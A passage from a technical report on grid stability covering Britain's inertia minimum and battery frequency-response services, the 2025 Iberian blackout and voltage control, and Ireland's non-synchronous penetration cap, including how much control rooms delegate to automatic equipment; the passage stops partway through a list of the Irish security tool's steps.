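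After approval, NESO had to give five working days' notice and then complete the ten weeks at 110 before lowering the minimum to 102, so 102 could not have applied before the middle of August 2026. Neither the decision nor the transition plan sets a date for the move to 110 or to 102, and a failed test would delay the move to 102, so the approval alone doesn't establish that 102 is in force.

### Floors on other grids

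Other system operators have used different reasoning to set their minimums. In the late 2010s ERCOT set the critical inertia level for Texas at 100 GVA.s. This is close to Britain's new figure, but it was meant to cover a much larger loss, 2,750 MW from two nuclear units. On a 60-hertz grid, that loss gives a RoCoF of about 0.8 hertz per second. ERCOT accepted this because large industrial customers had contracts to disconnect automatically at 59.7 hertz, and 100 GVA.s left them about half a second to do so before frequency reached 59.3 hertz, when ordinary customers would lose power.

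The island of Ireland has a far smaller grid, and its operators for years kept inertia above 23 GVA.s. At that level, a sudden loss of 500 MW makes frequency change at about 0.54 hertz per second. The operators are now buying more inertia from machines that don't generate power. The SEM Committee's *LCIS Procurement Phase 2 Decision Paper* (2026) sets each contract at between 0.9 and 4 GVA.s and excludes grid-forming equipment, which NESO accepted in its latest contracts.

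South Australia normally shares the inertia of the whole eastern Australian grid, so its local requirement matters when it is disconnected from its neighbours or at risk of disconnection. In 2018 AEMO set a minimum of 4.4 GVA.s for those conditions and 6 GVA.s for secure operation as an island. Four synchronous condensers with flywheels now supply 4.4 GVA.s together.

These levels for Texas, Ireland and South Australia are several years old, and operators revise them as their grids change. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean a more cautious operator, because each level depends on the largest loss, the relay settings and the speed of the automatic response.

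### What people decide

In the control room, software already does the calculations, and engineers arrange for machines to cover any shortfall in inertia. The engineers can also go beyond the approved policy in unusual conditions, such as severe weather.

The larger human decision comes months earlier, when NESO proposes how often frequency may fall below a given level and Ofgem accepts or rejects the proposal. Bell points out that NESO's method weighs costs against probabilities but does not determine which probability is acceptable, and recommends that NESO lead an industry-wide discussion of that question. Ofgem has waived the 2026 edition of the risk report, so NESO's next full assessment will be the 2027 edition.

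## Fast frequency response from batteries and other devices

NESO can run the British grid with less inertia than before because it can buy power that arrives within about a second of a fault. Batteries supply nearly all of it. The day before, NESO decides how much response to buy and how a battery's output must vary with frequency. Each battery then measures the frequency at its own grid connection and adjusts its output according to that rule, without instructions from an engineer.

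Steam turbine governors have also long responded to changes in grid frequency. But software sets a battery's response, so NESO can choose its shape. Battery owners compete in an auction to supply that response.

### Britain's three services

Dynamic Containment limits the change in frequency after a large, sudden loss of generation or demand. Dynamic Regulation and Dynamic Moderation correct the smaller deviations that happen all day. Regulation acts gradually, while Moderation acts quickly when frequency nears the edge of its normal range of 49.8 to 50.2 hertz. NESO buys each service in a low-frequency version, which adds power, and a high-frequency version, which absorbs it.

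The table shows what each service requires, with output as a share of the contracted amount.

| | Containment | Moderation | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts responding within | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Reaches full output within | 1 second | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Can hold full output for | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Output at 0.1 Hz from target | 2.3% | 5% | 46% |
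| Output at 0.2 Hz from target | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Output at 0.35 Hz from target | 52.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Output at 0.5 Hz from target | 100% | 100% | 100% |

NESO's *Response Services Service Terms* (2026), in force since 31 July 2026, defines each curve by a few points joined by straight lines. All three services normally have a deadband of 0.015 hertz on either side of 50 hertz, within which a battery must not respond. Outside the deadband, the Dynamic Containment response rises to only 5 per cent at a deviation of 0.2 hertz, then steeply to 100 per cent at 0.5 hertz.

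Suppose a battery has a 100 MW Dynamic Containment contract and the frequency is 49.65 hertz, a deviation of 0.35. Its required output is:

5 + 95 × (0.35 − 0.2) ÷ (0.5 − 0.2) = 52.5 MW

The one-second limit is fast enough even at the lowest inertia NESO plans to allow, provided NESO has bought enough battery response. With 102 GVA.s of inertia and a loss of 1.8 GW, frequency would fall at 0.44 hertz per second and reach 49.5 hertz after about 1.1 seconds if nothing responded. A battery that then took the full second allowed would reach full output about 2.1 seconds after the trip. Even if batteries supplied no power before then, frequency would have fallen to about 49.06 hertz, still above the 48.8 at which customers lose power. In practice it would fall less, because batteries would supply part of their power earlier.

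### Buying the response and checking it

NESO holds a daily auction for the following day's four-hour blocks. According to NESO's *Dynamic Response Services Provider Guidance* (2026), a unit can offer between 1 and 100 MW, and NESO pays only for availability, so an owner earns the same whether or not a major fault occurs. Before a unit can take part, it must pass tests that include a frequency sweep, a sudden step and a period on the live system. An engineer appointed by the owner signs off the results.

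The amount to buy is a human judgement, and NESO can revise it quickly. On 17 June 2026 it began buying roughly 200 to 400 MW more Dynamic Containment, according to its industry briefing, the *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026), because unexpected changes in power were pushing frequency outside its normal range more often. NESO had not yet found the cause. The extra contracts help to stop a deviation from growing but do little to keep frequency inside the normal range, because the response is small when the deviation is small. An extra 400 MW of contracts adds only 20 MW when the frequency is at 49.8 hertz, and about 147 MW at 49.7.

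A day-ahead auction also means that NESO must sometimes buy response before it knows how much it will need. NESO has proposed adding real-time purchases to the auction. It is also considering half-hour contracts, which NESO's *30-minute procurement of Dynamic Response services* (2026) estimates would save consumers about £9 million a year. Another proposal would replace the single national market with 12 zones, so that NESO could choose where the response is located.

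NESO checks afterwards whether the batteries followed the curve, allowing for the permitted delays. Owners of Dynamic Containment units must supply 20 readings a second for this check. An error of up to 3 per cent of the contracted amount does not reduce the payment, and an error of 7 per cent or more removes it entirely. Between those limits the payment falls linearly, so a 5 per cent error halves it. The worst half hour determines the performance score for the entire four-hour block. An owner also loses the payment for any half hour in which the unit was unavailable for more than 1.8 seconds (0.1 per cent of the time).

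A Dynamic Containment battery that delivered nothing would pass the error test on a day when frequency stayed within 0.12 hertz of its target, unless other data revealed the failure. Within that range, the response curve never requires more than 3 per cent of the contracted amount.

Large faults are therefore the main test of the service. It passed an early one in October 2020, less than 24 hours after its launch, when a cable importing 1,000 MW tripped. Relton, writing for the system operator in *A milestone moment*, reports that the 139 MW of batteries then under contract responded in under a second. This response shows that batteries can meet the speed requirement, but 139 MW was too small a share of the loss to show how a large fleet behaves.

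### Australia, Texas and Ireland

Australia has automated the choice of how much response to procure, as well as the response itself. AEMC's *Improving contingency FCAS arrangements* (2026), a decision by the commission that makes Australia's electricity market rules, describes how this works for frequency services, which Australia calls FCAS. In every dispatch interval, software run by the market operator, AEMO, calculates how much response the grid needs, based mainly on the largest loss that a single likely fault could cause. It chooses energy output and response together to minimise total cost.

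The software can also reduce the output of the largest unit when that is cheaper than buying more response. AEMO allows this in some circumstances, and since 4 September 2026 the rules have required it to make reasonable efforts to do so. AEMO's staff still decide when the method is appropriate. AEMC declined to push for wider use because modelling had found only modest benefits, concentrated in a few intervals. Some companies also warned that the required volume of response could become more volatile when prices were high.

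Australia's one-second services opened on 9 October 2023. Energy-Storage.news' *‘Highly attractive’ revenues forecast in Australia’s new Very Fast ancillary services opportunity* reports that AEMO would buy no more than 50 MW at first. By January 2024 the limits were 175 MW for raising frequency and 100 MW for lowering it, according to pv magazine Australia's *Cornwall backs new FCAS markets to deliver big profits for batteries* (2024). AEMO's *Very Fast FCAS Market Transition* explains that the size of each later increase depended on how much capacity had registered and taken part, and that AEMO monitored performance throughout. A new limit took effect as late as September 2024, so the early limits are a poor guide to present volumes. The gradual start is a sensible way to hand a task to devices that have not yet been through a major fault together.

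The large industrial customers in Texas described earlier respond in a single step, providing their full contracted amount at once when frequency falls to 0.3 hertz below normal. At the same deviation, a British Dynamic Containment battery would supply about 37 per cent of its contracted amount. The single step provides more help sooner after a very large loss, but it can exceed what the grid needs after a smaller loss that only just reaches the threshold.

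System operators on the island of Ireland buy fast frequency response as one of many services. A Northern Irish procurement notice on Find a Tender, the British government's contracts website, lists it in a separate lot from inertia and from primary operating reserve, the next stage of response. Fast frequency response therefore has its own price there, as it does in Britain and Australia.

### How the response can fail

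A battery can run out of energy, so the owner of one with a 100 MW Dynamic Containment contract must be able to deliver 25 MWh. That is enough for 15 minutes at full output or nearly 29 minutes at 49.65 hertz. Engineers have that long to bring in slower reserves.

Recharging takes longer because a battery may not drift from its notified schedule to recover energy, and owners must submit schedules an hour ahead. In NESO's example, a battery with a 50 MWh obligation delivers 2 MWh in the first half hour of a block. Its obligation falls to 48 MWh, it recovers the missing energy during the fifth half hour, and the full 50 MWh applies again from the sixth. If a second fault soon follows the first, batteries may have less energy left to respond. An owner who has followed these rules still receives payment if the battery runs empty, so NESO bears the risk of an unusually long disturbance.

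Errors in local measurement matter most on the steep parts of the curves. For a 100 MW contract, a 0.01 hertz error changes the output by 3.2 MW under Dynamic Containment and by 9.5 MW under Dynamic Moderation. A device calculates frequency from the voltage wave, which a nearby short circuit can briefly distort. On 9 August 2019, a sudden shift in that wave falsely triggered the relays on about 150 MW of small generators. If a battery's meter is faulty and the later check relies on the same readings, the battery will seem to have performed correctly.

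Wrong settings can also stay hidden, because everyday operation uses only the lowest 5 per cent of the Dynamic Containment curve. An error in the steep part might not show until a serious fault. The entry tests should catch such errors, but they can't catch mistakes made in later software updates.

A large number of correctly configured batteries could also make frequency overshoot 50 hertz. Each may be responding to a frequency reading that is half a second old, so as frequency recovers, they can all briefly supply more power than the curve requires. Providers with high-frequency contracts would then bring frequency down again. Lower inertia increases this risk because frequency moves further during the delay. At the RoCoF in the example above, it moves 0.22 hertz in half a second. The gradual curves reduce the risk, and NESO also requires Dynamic Containment providers to take at least half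 a second to reach full output.

Batteries can also change output together because their contracts all switch at the same moment. NESO proposed a gradual transition, with a ramp over the ten seconds before each new contract period. Most owners said this would be a significant change for them, and almost all preferred to ramp during the first ten seconds of the new period. According to its *Dynamic Response Submission Document*, NESO withdrew the proposal so that it could study how the later timing would affect its other services.

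Owners can also misreport. NESO plans to check for owners who declare units unavailable to conceal poor performance, and for live data that disagree with data submitted later. The planned checks indicate that NESO is worried about misreporting, but not how often it happens.

### The rules Ofgem approved and rejected in July 2026

On 1 July 2026 Ofgem approved six of eight proposed changes to the terms of these services and rejected the other two. One change, which took effect on 31 July, applies to units in the Balancing Mechanism, which send NESO a schedule of their planned output. Under Ofgem's *Decision to approve Dynamic Response Services proposed amendments* (2026), a unit that turns off the flag for this schedule now counts as unavailable. One company objected that the flag did not affect whether a battery could respond. NESO answered that it receives no schedule from a unit when the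 flag is off. Two smaller approved changes updated the guidance on combining contracts and corrected the names in some formulas.

The other three approvals apply from 1 January 2027, as Ofgem's *Decision to approve proposed Dynamic Response Services amendments* (2026) sets out:

- Owners must send schedules and live metering even when they have no contract. A unit that submits less than 80 per cent of either over a period of up to 28 days cannot enter the auctions.
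- An owner who reports a unit as switched off on NESO's instruction, when NESO gave no such instruction, loses payment for that half hour.
- NESO may publish the penalties it imposes on each provider, which should give outsiders better evidence of how often units fail.

The data rule is mainly meant to help the control room. When small batteries outside the Balancing Mechanism discharge, NESO sees what looks like a fall in demand. Engineers may therefore prepare for a rise in demand that those batteries are about to meet. NESO chose 80 per cent so that an unnoticed fault over a bank holiday weekend would not exclude a unit. One respondent pointed out that the same allowance lets owners withhold data when the grid is under stress. Owners also face no penalty for departing from a schedule outside their contracted hours, so engineers can use the schedules only as a rough guide.

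Ofgem rejected a set of four escalating penalties for repeated breaches. The first would have removed payment for the half hour concerned, and the second for the whole four-hour block. The third would have suspended the unit for 28 days, and the fourth would have removed it from the market. Owners broadly accepted the idea but objected to automatic use of the two heaviest penalties. After the consultation, NESO dropped the automatic use and referred many of the owners' other questions to a guidance document that the owners had not seen. Ofgem's *Decision to reject proposed Dynamic Response Services amendments* (2026) concludes that Ofgem could not tell whether the new version met the owners' concerns.

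Ofgem also rejected a wider power to suspend units, for much the same reason. Owners wanted clearer definitions of "persistent" and "material" failure, and NESO had again relied on the missing guidance. Ofgem supported the aim of both proposals. NESO's *Static Firm Frequency Response and Dynamic Response Consultation updates* said a new consultation would probably begin in autumn 2026.

### What the control room keeps and what it gives up

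Control room engineers do not approve each battery's response to a fault. NESO still controls the volume of response, the response curve and the monitoring, and it can switch the response off.

Engineers can switch off a unit, or any of the services it provides, with an electronic disarming instruction, and can switch it back on with a similar instruction. The owner has two minutes to comply and is still paid while the unit is off, so has no financial reason to resist. Two minutes is too slow to stop a response that is going wrong. On 9 August 2019, for example, frequency reached the level for load shedding after 76 seconds. Engineers can therefore remove a unit they no longer trust, but they cannot veto what it does in the meantime. This arrangement is the last of the four levels of authority set out earlier, in which the software acts and reports.

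Despite that high level of authority, this delegation has caused less argument than automated dispatch. It took no task away from engineers, because governors and rotating machines had always handled the first seconds. A battery's response is also easy to check, since anyone with an accurate frequency reading and the published curve can calculate what it should have been. Dispatch decisions are harder to check because they depend on prices, network limits and forecasts, so the owner of a unit that the software passed over can reasonably suspect a mistake.

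Owners choose to enter these markets and earn money for being available. Their trade group backed the lower minimum for inertia together with a plan to buy 200 MW more Dynamic Containment, according to Regen's *Electricity Storage Network response to Ofgem’s Frequency Risk and Control Report consultation* (2025). Its members would sell this service, so their support is weak evidence that the arrangement is safe.

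The owners let software change a battery's output by as much as 100 MW within a second, but they resisted a rule in the penalty ladder that would suspend the battery for 28 days without anyone reviewing the case. The distinction they seem to be making is reasonable, because a review would take too long during a fault, whereas a decision about suspension can wait for one.

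## Voltage control and the Iberian blackout of 2025

Voltage has to be corrected close to where it goes wrong, whereas a battery can help to correct frequency from almost anywhere on a grid. In Spain, control-room engineers switched much of the voltage-control equipment by hand. On 28 April 2025 the voltage rose faster than they could respond, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

### Why lightly loaded lines raise the voltage

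A power line's electric field produces reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, which changes little from hour to hour. Its magnetic field absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current, which changes a great deal.

A typical 400 kV line 100 km long produces about 60 MVAr (megavolt-amperes reactive, the unit of reactive power). When it carries 600 MW, it also absorbs about 68 MVAr, so the two nearly cancel. When it carries only 200 MW, it absorbs less than 8 MVAr, and the surplus of more than 50 MVAr raises the nearby voltage. The higher voltage makes the line produce still more reactive power, about 71 MVAr at 435 kV.

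Anything that reduces the load on the lines therefore tends to raise the voltage, including cutting exports or disconnecting customers. Spanish engineers often took lightly loaded lines out of service to lower the voltage. They also used shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. A typical reactor on Spain's 400 kV grid absorbs about 150 MVAr when connected and nothing when disconnected, so it cannot follow a changing voltage.

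A synchronous generator can help control voltage. Its regulator strengthens or weakens the rotor's magnetic field as the voltage changes, which makes the generator supply or absorb reactive power. An inverter can also supply or absorb reactive power, using software instead of a rotor, even when there is no sun or wind, if it draws a little power from the grid.

### What was automatic in Spain

*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, describes how Spain controlled each kind of equipment at the time of the blackout. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain and have an interest in the findings, paid for the review.

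| Equipment | Control in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gas power stations | Automatic, following a target for the grid voltage |
| Nuclear power stations | Automatic at the generator, but staff made the adjustments needed to meet the grid target |
| Wind and solar plants | Automatic, but following the plant's own output and not the voltage |
| Shunt reactors and capacitors | Mostly switched by hand |
| Lines taken out of service to lower the voltage | Switched by hand |
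| Transformers with adjustable ratios | Some automatic, some by hand |

Wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their output. At a power factor of 0.98, the strongest absorption that EPRI reports, a plant producing 500 MW absorbs about 100 MVAr. It stops absorbing reactive power if it stops producing, even if the voltage is already too high. According to EPRI, almost all other grids with a lot of renewable power gave up this practice ten to twenty years ago. A grid can still run safely this way if enough other equipment responds to the voltage, but in central and southern Spain only synchronous generators did.

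### The morning of 28 April

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from system operators and regulators to explain the blackout, not to assign liability. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026 and summarised it in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Spain's system operator, Red Eléctrica, and its energy regulator, CNMC, had staff on the panel, but the two chairs came from Austria and Hungary.

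Warning signs preceded the blackout. On 22 April the voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 440 kV in places. On the night of 27 April, one of the two generators that Red Eléctrica had scheduled to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable. EPRI notes that Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement, so the grid had fewer large voltage-controlling generators on 28 April than on any other day that year. From 10:30 that morning the voltage swung widely, at one point by about 45 kV in five minutes, and protection devices disconnected some large customers.

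Power and voltage then repeatedly rose and fell in two oscillations, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's detailed account of the final report. The first had a frequency of 0.63 hertz, or one swing every 1.6 seconds, and the panel traced it to unstable power electronics in part of southern Spain. In the second, which was slower at 0.2 hertz, large regions of the European grid swung against each other.

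Engineers in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure, cutting Spain's exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, and the oscillations died down. Both measures also raised the voltage, because they left more lines in service with less power flowing through them. To cut exports, engineers reduced the output of renewable plants, which then absorbed less reactive power.

The voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, so engineers had disconnected shunt reactors to raise it. EPRI found that in one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors and reconnected five lines. Over the morning, they carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. Software that checks whether a grid could survive the next fault typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so engineers switching at that pace can be working from outdated results.

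### Eighty-four seconds

At 12:32:00 voltages on the 400 kV grid were below 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe. About 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Voltages then began to rise in many places at once. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and, because they ran at a fixed power factor, also absorbed less reactive power. Another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar generation reduced output or disconnected, for reasons the panel could not establish. Demand on local networks appeared to increase by about 317 MW, partly because high voltage was causing rooftop solar systems to shut down.

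| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, shuts down |

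Each trip removed generation that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants. As generation disappeared, the frequency fell, and relays disconnected customers as designed. Disconnecting customers is the right response to a shortage of power, but it lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. According to EPRI, this may have made the overvoltage worse. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain.

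### What automatic reactors could have changed

The case for automation rests on the 42 per cent of reactor capacity that was not connected at 12:32. Engineers had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large trip, and ENTSO-E's panel concluded that manual switching was too slow to connect that capacity in time. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations also showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

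Automatic switching for voltage control is well established. A local controller measures the voltage and connects or disconnects a nearby reactor without a signal from a control room. France's system operator uses such controllers on about half of its reactors and capacitors. EPRI also describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, during which 35 devices switched automatically and helped keep customers connected.

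Automatic reactors would have helped in Spain only with suitable settings. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the transformer near Granada tripped when the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV. The voltage was too high on its other side, in the 220 kV network that collected power from the plants. A controller that connected a reactor at 420 kV, or at Spain's limit of 435 kV, would not have acted at that substation before the trip. It would have needed a lower threshold or a rule based on how fast the voltage was rising. EPRI found rises of more than 15 kV in 30 seconds.

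The controller would also have had to ignore the oscillations. At 0.2 hertz, each swing lasts five seconds, so a controller that reacted within a second or two might have switched the reactor in and out repeatedly. A delay of ten or fifteen seconds would avoid most of this switching and still fit within the 57 seconds available. An automatic scheme might well have disconnected reactors when the voltage dipped, as the engineers did, but it could have reconnected them when the voltage rose, without waiting for someone to notice.

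### The automatic devices that failed

Slow human switching was only one of the causes. During the cascade itself, protection devices disconnected plants automatically, and at many plants their settings were wrong. The panel found some devices set to trip at voltages the rules required plants to withstand, and some that tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Even correct settings would have left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

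Fixed power factor control was also automatic, and it worked as designed. It made the voltage less stable because it was not designed to respond to voltage.

The rules required a conventional generator to meet its reactive power target in 75 per cent of the five-minute readings in each hour, so it could miss three of the twelve. The panel found that several large generators fell short even of that and faced no financial penalty. EPRI questions whether the targets used in the panel's earlier factual report allowed for the different way nuclear stations control voltage.

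Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed generators that had not absorbed the reactive power required of them. It said its reactors had worked correctly but, as static equipment, could not replace generators that respond continuously. That limitation is real and also applies to automatic reactors, since each still switches in a single large step. But it doesn't explain why so much reactor capacity was disconnected when the voltage rose.

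According to pv magazine, engineers also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. A display of that gap might have prompted them to call the power stations during the morning, while there was still time. In recordings that Endesa gave to EPRI, engineers discussed the shortage of voltage-controlling generators in the south and said the market's merit order, which calls on cheaper plants first, made it harder to get more. EPRI, writing before the final report, found no explanation of why engineers had not started hydroelectric stations, many of which can start quickly. Faster reactor switching would not have improved these decisions, which were made over hours.

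Inertia made little difference. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that "even with significantly higher inertia values" Spain and Portugal would still have lost synchronism. An electrical force keeps generators in different regions turning in step, and the trips weakened it too quickly. More rotating mass would not have removed the excess reactive power. Synchronous machines would have helped mainly by regulating voltage, which suitably programmed inverters can also do.

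### What the panel recommended

The panel, which cannot enforce its recommendations, proposed that system operators control shunt reactors automatically and that generators, including wind and solar plants, respond to voltage wherever possible. It also wanted engineers to be able to see available reactive power reserves in real time. It recommended that Spain apply the European voltage range of 380 to 420 kV, which would restore a margin below the level at which plants disconnect. The panel also called for checks on protection settings, slower changes in plant output, and emergency schemes that can detect a rapid voltage rise as well as a fall in frequency.

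For reactors, this means replacing manual switching with closed-loop control. Wind and solar plants already follow an automatic rule, so replacing it with a better one takes no decisions away from engineers.

### What Spain has changed

Spain was preparing new voltage rules before the blackout, and Red Eléctrica held a webinar on the proposed service in January 2024. CNMC approved the rules on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout. Under them, renewable plants can volunteer to follow voltage or reactive power targets that Red Eléctrica sends in real time, and the plants' controls make the adjustments. In October, Red Eléctrica (2025) authorised the first renewable plants, which gain priority in dispatch over plants without this capability. Red Eléctrica expected the service to begin on 1 January 2026, but it began on 17 March.

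CNMC's *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026* (2026) reports that 334 installations had applied by January, but only 77 had been tested and 35 had passed. Many others could control voltage but had no means of receiving targets that changed in real time. In March Red Eléctrica offered them a simpler option, a fixed target that it can change only with long notice. Because this option carries no payment or penalties, CNMC acknowledges that plants may have little reason to comply, or to provide the service when they are not producing power. The June resolution revised the payments to make real-time control more attractive.

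By the end of October 2026, 15 GW of renewables had qualified for real-time control out of a possible 32.5 GW, according to *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026). Acosta points out that a qualified plant can provide the service but does not necessarily do so all the time. Red Eléctrica had been running more gas power stations to hold the voltage, and CNMC reported in October that Red Eléctrica was starting to need them less for this.

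New grid equipment has been slower to arrive. In July 2025 the government approved 65 projects to improve voltage control, damp oscillations and strengthen the grid. A year later Red Eléctrica proposed to spend another €607 million. The CNMC responded by criticising the company for failing to carry out investments already in the plan (Monforte, 2026, *La CNMC critica la falta de ejecución de las inversiones planificadas*).

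The government then approved a €615 million package. In *El Gobierno aprueba la tercera modificación*, the energy ministry (MITECO) lists four electronic compensators, which can adjust reactive power continuously, and eight reactors with magnetically controlled cores, which allow finer control than ordinary reactors. The ministry expects the equipment to save €440 to €460 million a year by replacing gas power stations that run only to stabilise the grid.

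The package also includes twenty ordinary reactors. If engineers still have to switch them by hand, only those already connected when a voltage rise like that of 28 April begins will help against it. The ministry's list covers new and replacement equipment, so it does not show whether Red Eléctrica is automating its existing reactors.

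## Ireland's limit on non-synchronous power and its online security tools

Ireland and Northern Ireland share one small grid, and only direct-current cables link it to Great Britain. Its two system operators, EirGrid in Ireland and SONI in Northern Ireland, cap the share of power that may come at any moment from sources that do not turn in step with the grid. They call this share system non-synchronous penetration (SNSP). Engineers in the Dublin and Belfast control rooms can follow the cap by watching one number, but they depend on software for the much harder task of working out whether the grid would survive a particular fault.

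### The formula

In its basic form, the measure is:

SNSP = (wind and solar output + direct-current imports) ÷ (demand + direct-current exports)

Imports count as non-synchronous because they arrive through power electronics. Suppose wind and solar plants produce 4,500 MW and one cable imports 300 MW, while demand is 6,000 MW and another cable exports 400 MW. SNSP is then 4,800 ÷ 6,400, or 75 per cent, and synchronous generators supply the other 1,600 MW. If the cap is 75 per cent, engineers cannot accept more wind power unless demand or exports rise. Another 200 MW of exports would allow 150 MW more wind power, with synchronous generators supplying the remaining 50 MW.

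EirGrid and SONI's *System Non-Synchronous Penetration Calculation Update* (2025) adds discharging batteries to the top of the fraction and charging batteries to the bottom. It also includes an estimate for small wind and solar installations, based on conditions at the large ones. The new formula counts imports and exports separately, as in the example. The older formula used the net flow across all the cables, which would give 4,500 ÷ 6,100, or 73.8 per cent, for the same grid.

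The operators describe SNSP as an approximation. They use it to guard against several dangers, including unstable voltage, fast changes in frequency and generators falling out of step after a fault. Those dangers also depend on which machines are running and where, which the ratio doesn't measure.

### From 50 per cent to 75

EirGrid and SONI introduced the measure after studies in 2010 and meant the cap to be temporary. The table shows how much wind and solar power each level would allow in the example above, with demand, imports and exports unchanged.

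| SNSP | Status | Wind and solar allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cap in 2010 | 2,900 MW |
| 65% | Cap by 2020 | 3,860 MW |
| 75% | Cap since 2022 | 4,500 MW |
| 80% | Trial planned for 2025 | 4,820 MW |
| 95% | Target for 2030 | 5,780 MW |

Val Escudero, Ryan and colleagues reported the first two levels in *Enhancing Decision Support Tools in Ireland and Northern Ireland Control Centres* and expected the cap to reach 75 per cent by 2021. EirGrid announced that increase in April 2022, according to *Eirgrid raises System Non-Synchronous Penetration limit to 75%* (2022), a discussion on the Irish forum Boards.ie.

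The cap was still 75 per cent at the start of September 2026. EirGrid and SONI's *Weekly Operational Constraints Update* (2026) lists no trial at 80 per cent for that week, although the revised formula has been on trial since May 2025.

That is well behind EirGrid and SONI's *Operational Policy Roadmap 2025-2035* (2025), which set out trials at 80 and then 85 per cent. The operators planned to remove the cap in 2027, provided they had enough local rules to replace it. They aimed to be able to run the grid at up to 95 per cent by 2030 and close to 100 per cent by 2035.

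### Testing a looser rule on the real grid

Before loosening a rule, the operators study the change in simulations. A committee of experienced operations staff then decides whether to allow a trial, in which the control rooms run the grid under the new rule and specialists record what happens. Staff can suspend the trial at any time. Afterwards the committee can drop the change, extend the trial or make the new rule permanent.

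Raising Ireland's limit on the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF) from 0.5 to 1 hertz per second took more than a decade. Studies from 2010 found that a grid with the planned amount of wind would sometimes exceed the existing limit after a large loss. *Stability Assessment of Low-Inertia Power Systems* (Hurtado, Jafarian and colleagues, 2024) describes how owners then tested whether their generators could withstand the higher rate, and how they and the local network companies changed protection settings. A trial of the new limit began in June 2020, and the limit became permanent in May 2023.

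A trial is good evidence that ordinary operation works under the new rule, but weaker evidence about severe faults, because few may happen while the grid is near the limit. The operators have to rely mostly on simulations to judge how the grid would handle them.

The operators also keep a minimum number of large conventional generating units running at all times, partly to control voltage. If the main line between the two parts of the island tripped, each part would need enough units of its own. At the end of 2024, EirGrid cut Ireland's minimum from five units to four, which lowered the all-island minimum from eight to seven.

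Northern Ireland's minimum number of running units then fell from three to two. After a trial that began in August 2025, SONI (2026) announced in May that the grid could run securely with two units under defined conditions. The requirement for the whole island is still seven, so when Northern Ireland runs two, Ireland has to run five. The change gives the operators more choice about where the seventh unit runs. The roadmap's goal is three units or fewer by 2030 and the ability to run with none by 2035.

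This rule can limit wind output even when SNSP is below its cap. On a night with 3,000 MW of demand and no imports or exports, a 75 per cent cap leaves 750 MW for synchronous generators, or about 107 MW for each of seven units. Large gas units generally can't run steadily at such a low output, so they would have to produce more and wind farms would have to produce less.

### Why progress has slowed

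In March 2026, EirGrid and SONI's *Shaping Our Electricity Future Advisory Council Meeting #13* (2026) reported delays to key initiatives because of how data centres respond to faults. The operators had not yet assessed the effect on the roadmap. EirGrid and SONI's *Shaping Our Electricity Future Advisory Council Meeting #14* (2026) reported that the initiatives were still delayed in May.

A short circuit on the transmission grid makes the voltage dip over a wide area. Protection equipment in many data centres then switches them to a backup supply, so the grid suddenly loses a lot of demand and frequency rises. EirGrid's *Fault Ride Through / Active Power Recovery / Rate of Change of Frequency* (2026) reports these losses growing from 74 MW in a January 2022 fault to about 480 MW in a Dublin fault on 6 June 2026, roughly half of what the data centres were using.

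Both were faults on a single phase, one of the three conductors of a circuit. EirGrid estimates that some three-phase faults could remove 90 per cent of data-centre demand. That demand peaked at about 1,000 MW in June 2026, so a single fault could have removed 900 MW. The operators allow one fault to disconnect at most 900 MW of demand and exports combined. With 23 GVA.s of inertia, the long-standing minimum, losing 900 MW of demand would make frequency rise at 0.98 hertz per second, just inside the limit on its rate of change. The operators have since adopted an interim minimum of 28 GVA.s, which reduces the rate to 0.80 hertz per second.

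They also restrict exports, because a fault can interrupt those too. Lower exports reduce the amount of wind allowed under the SNSP cap. In the earlier example, cutting exports from 400 MW to zero would reduce the permitted wind and solar output from 4,500 to 4,200 MW. EirGrid has asked the Irish regulator to approve rules requiring data centres to stay connected through faults. Its simulations indicate that extra inertia, fast response and voltage support could not solve the problem on their own.

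### Simulating the next fault

Fixed rules such as the SNSP cap come from studies done in advance. Val Escudero and colleagues, who work for EirGrid and SONI, explain that such rules can be too cautious in some conditions and inadequate in others. The operators therefore also check the grid's current state. EirGrid began using its Wind Security Assessment Tool in Dublin in 2010. An all-island version went into use in both operators' control rooms on 19 November 2012, according to EirGrid and SONI's *DS3 Wind Security Assessment Tool (WSAT) Workstream Plan 2014* (2014). It ran every 15 minutes at that time and later every five.

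Each run has six steps:

1. Software combines measurements from across the grid into one consistent picture of voltages and power flows, a process called state estimation.
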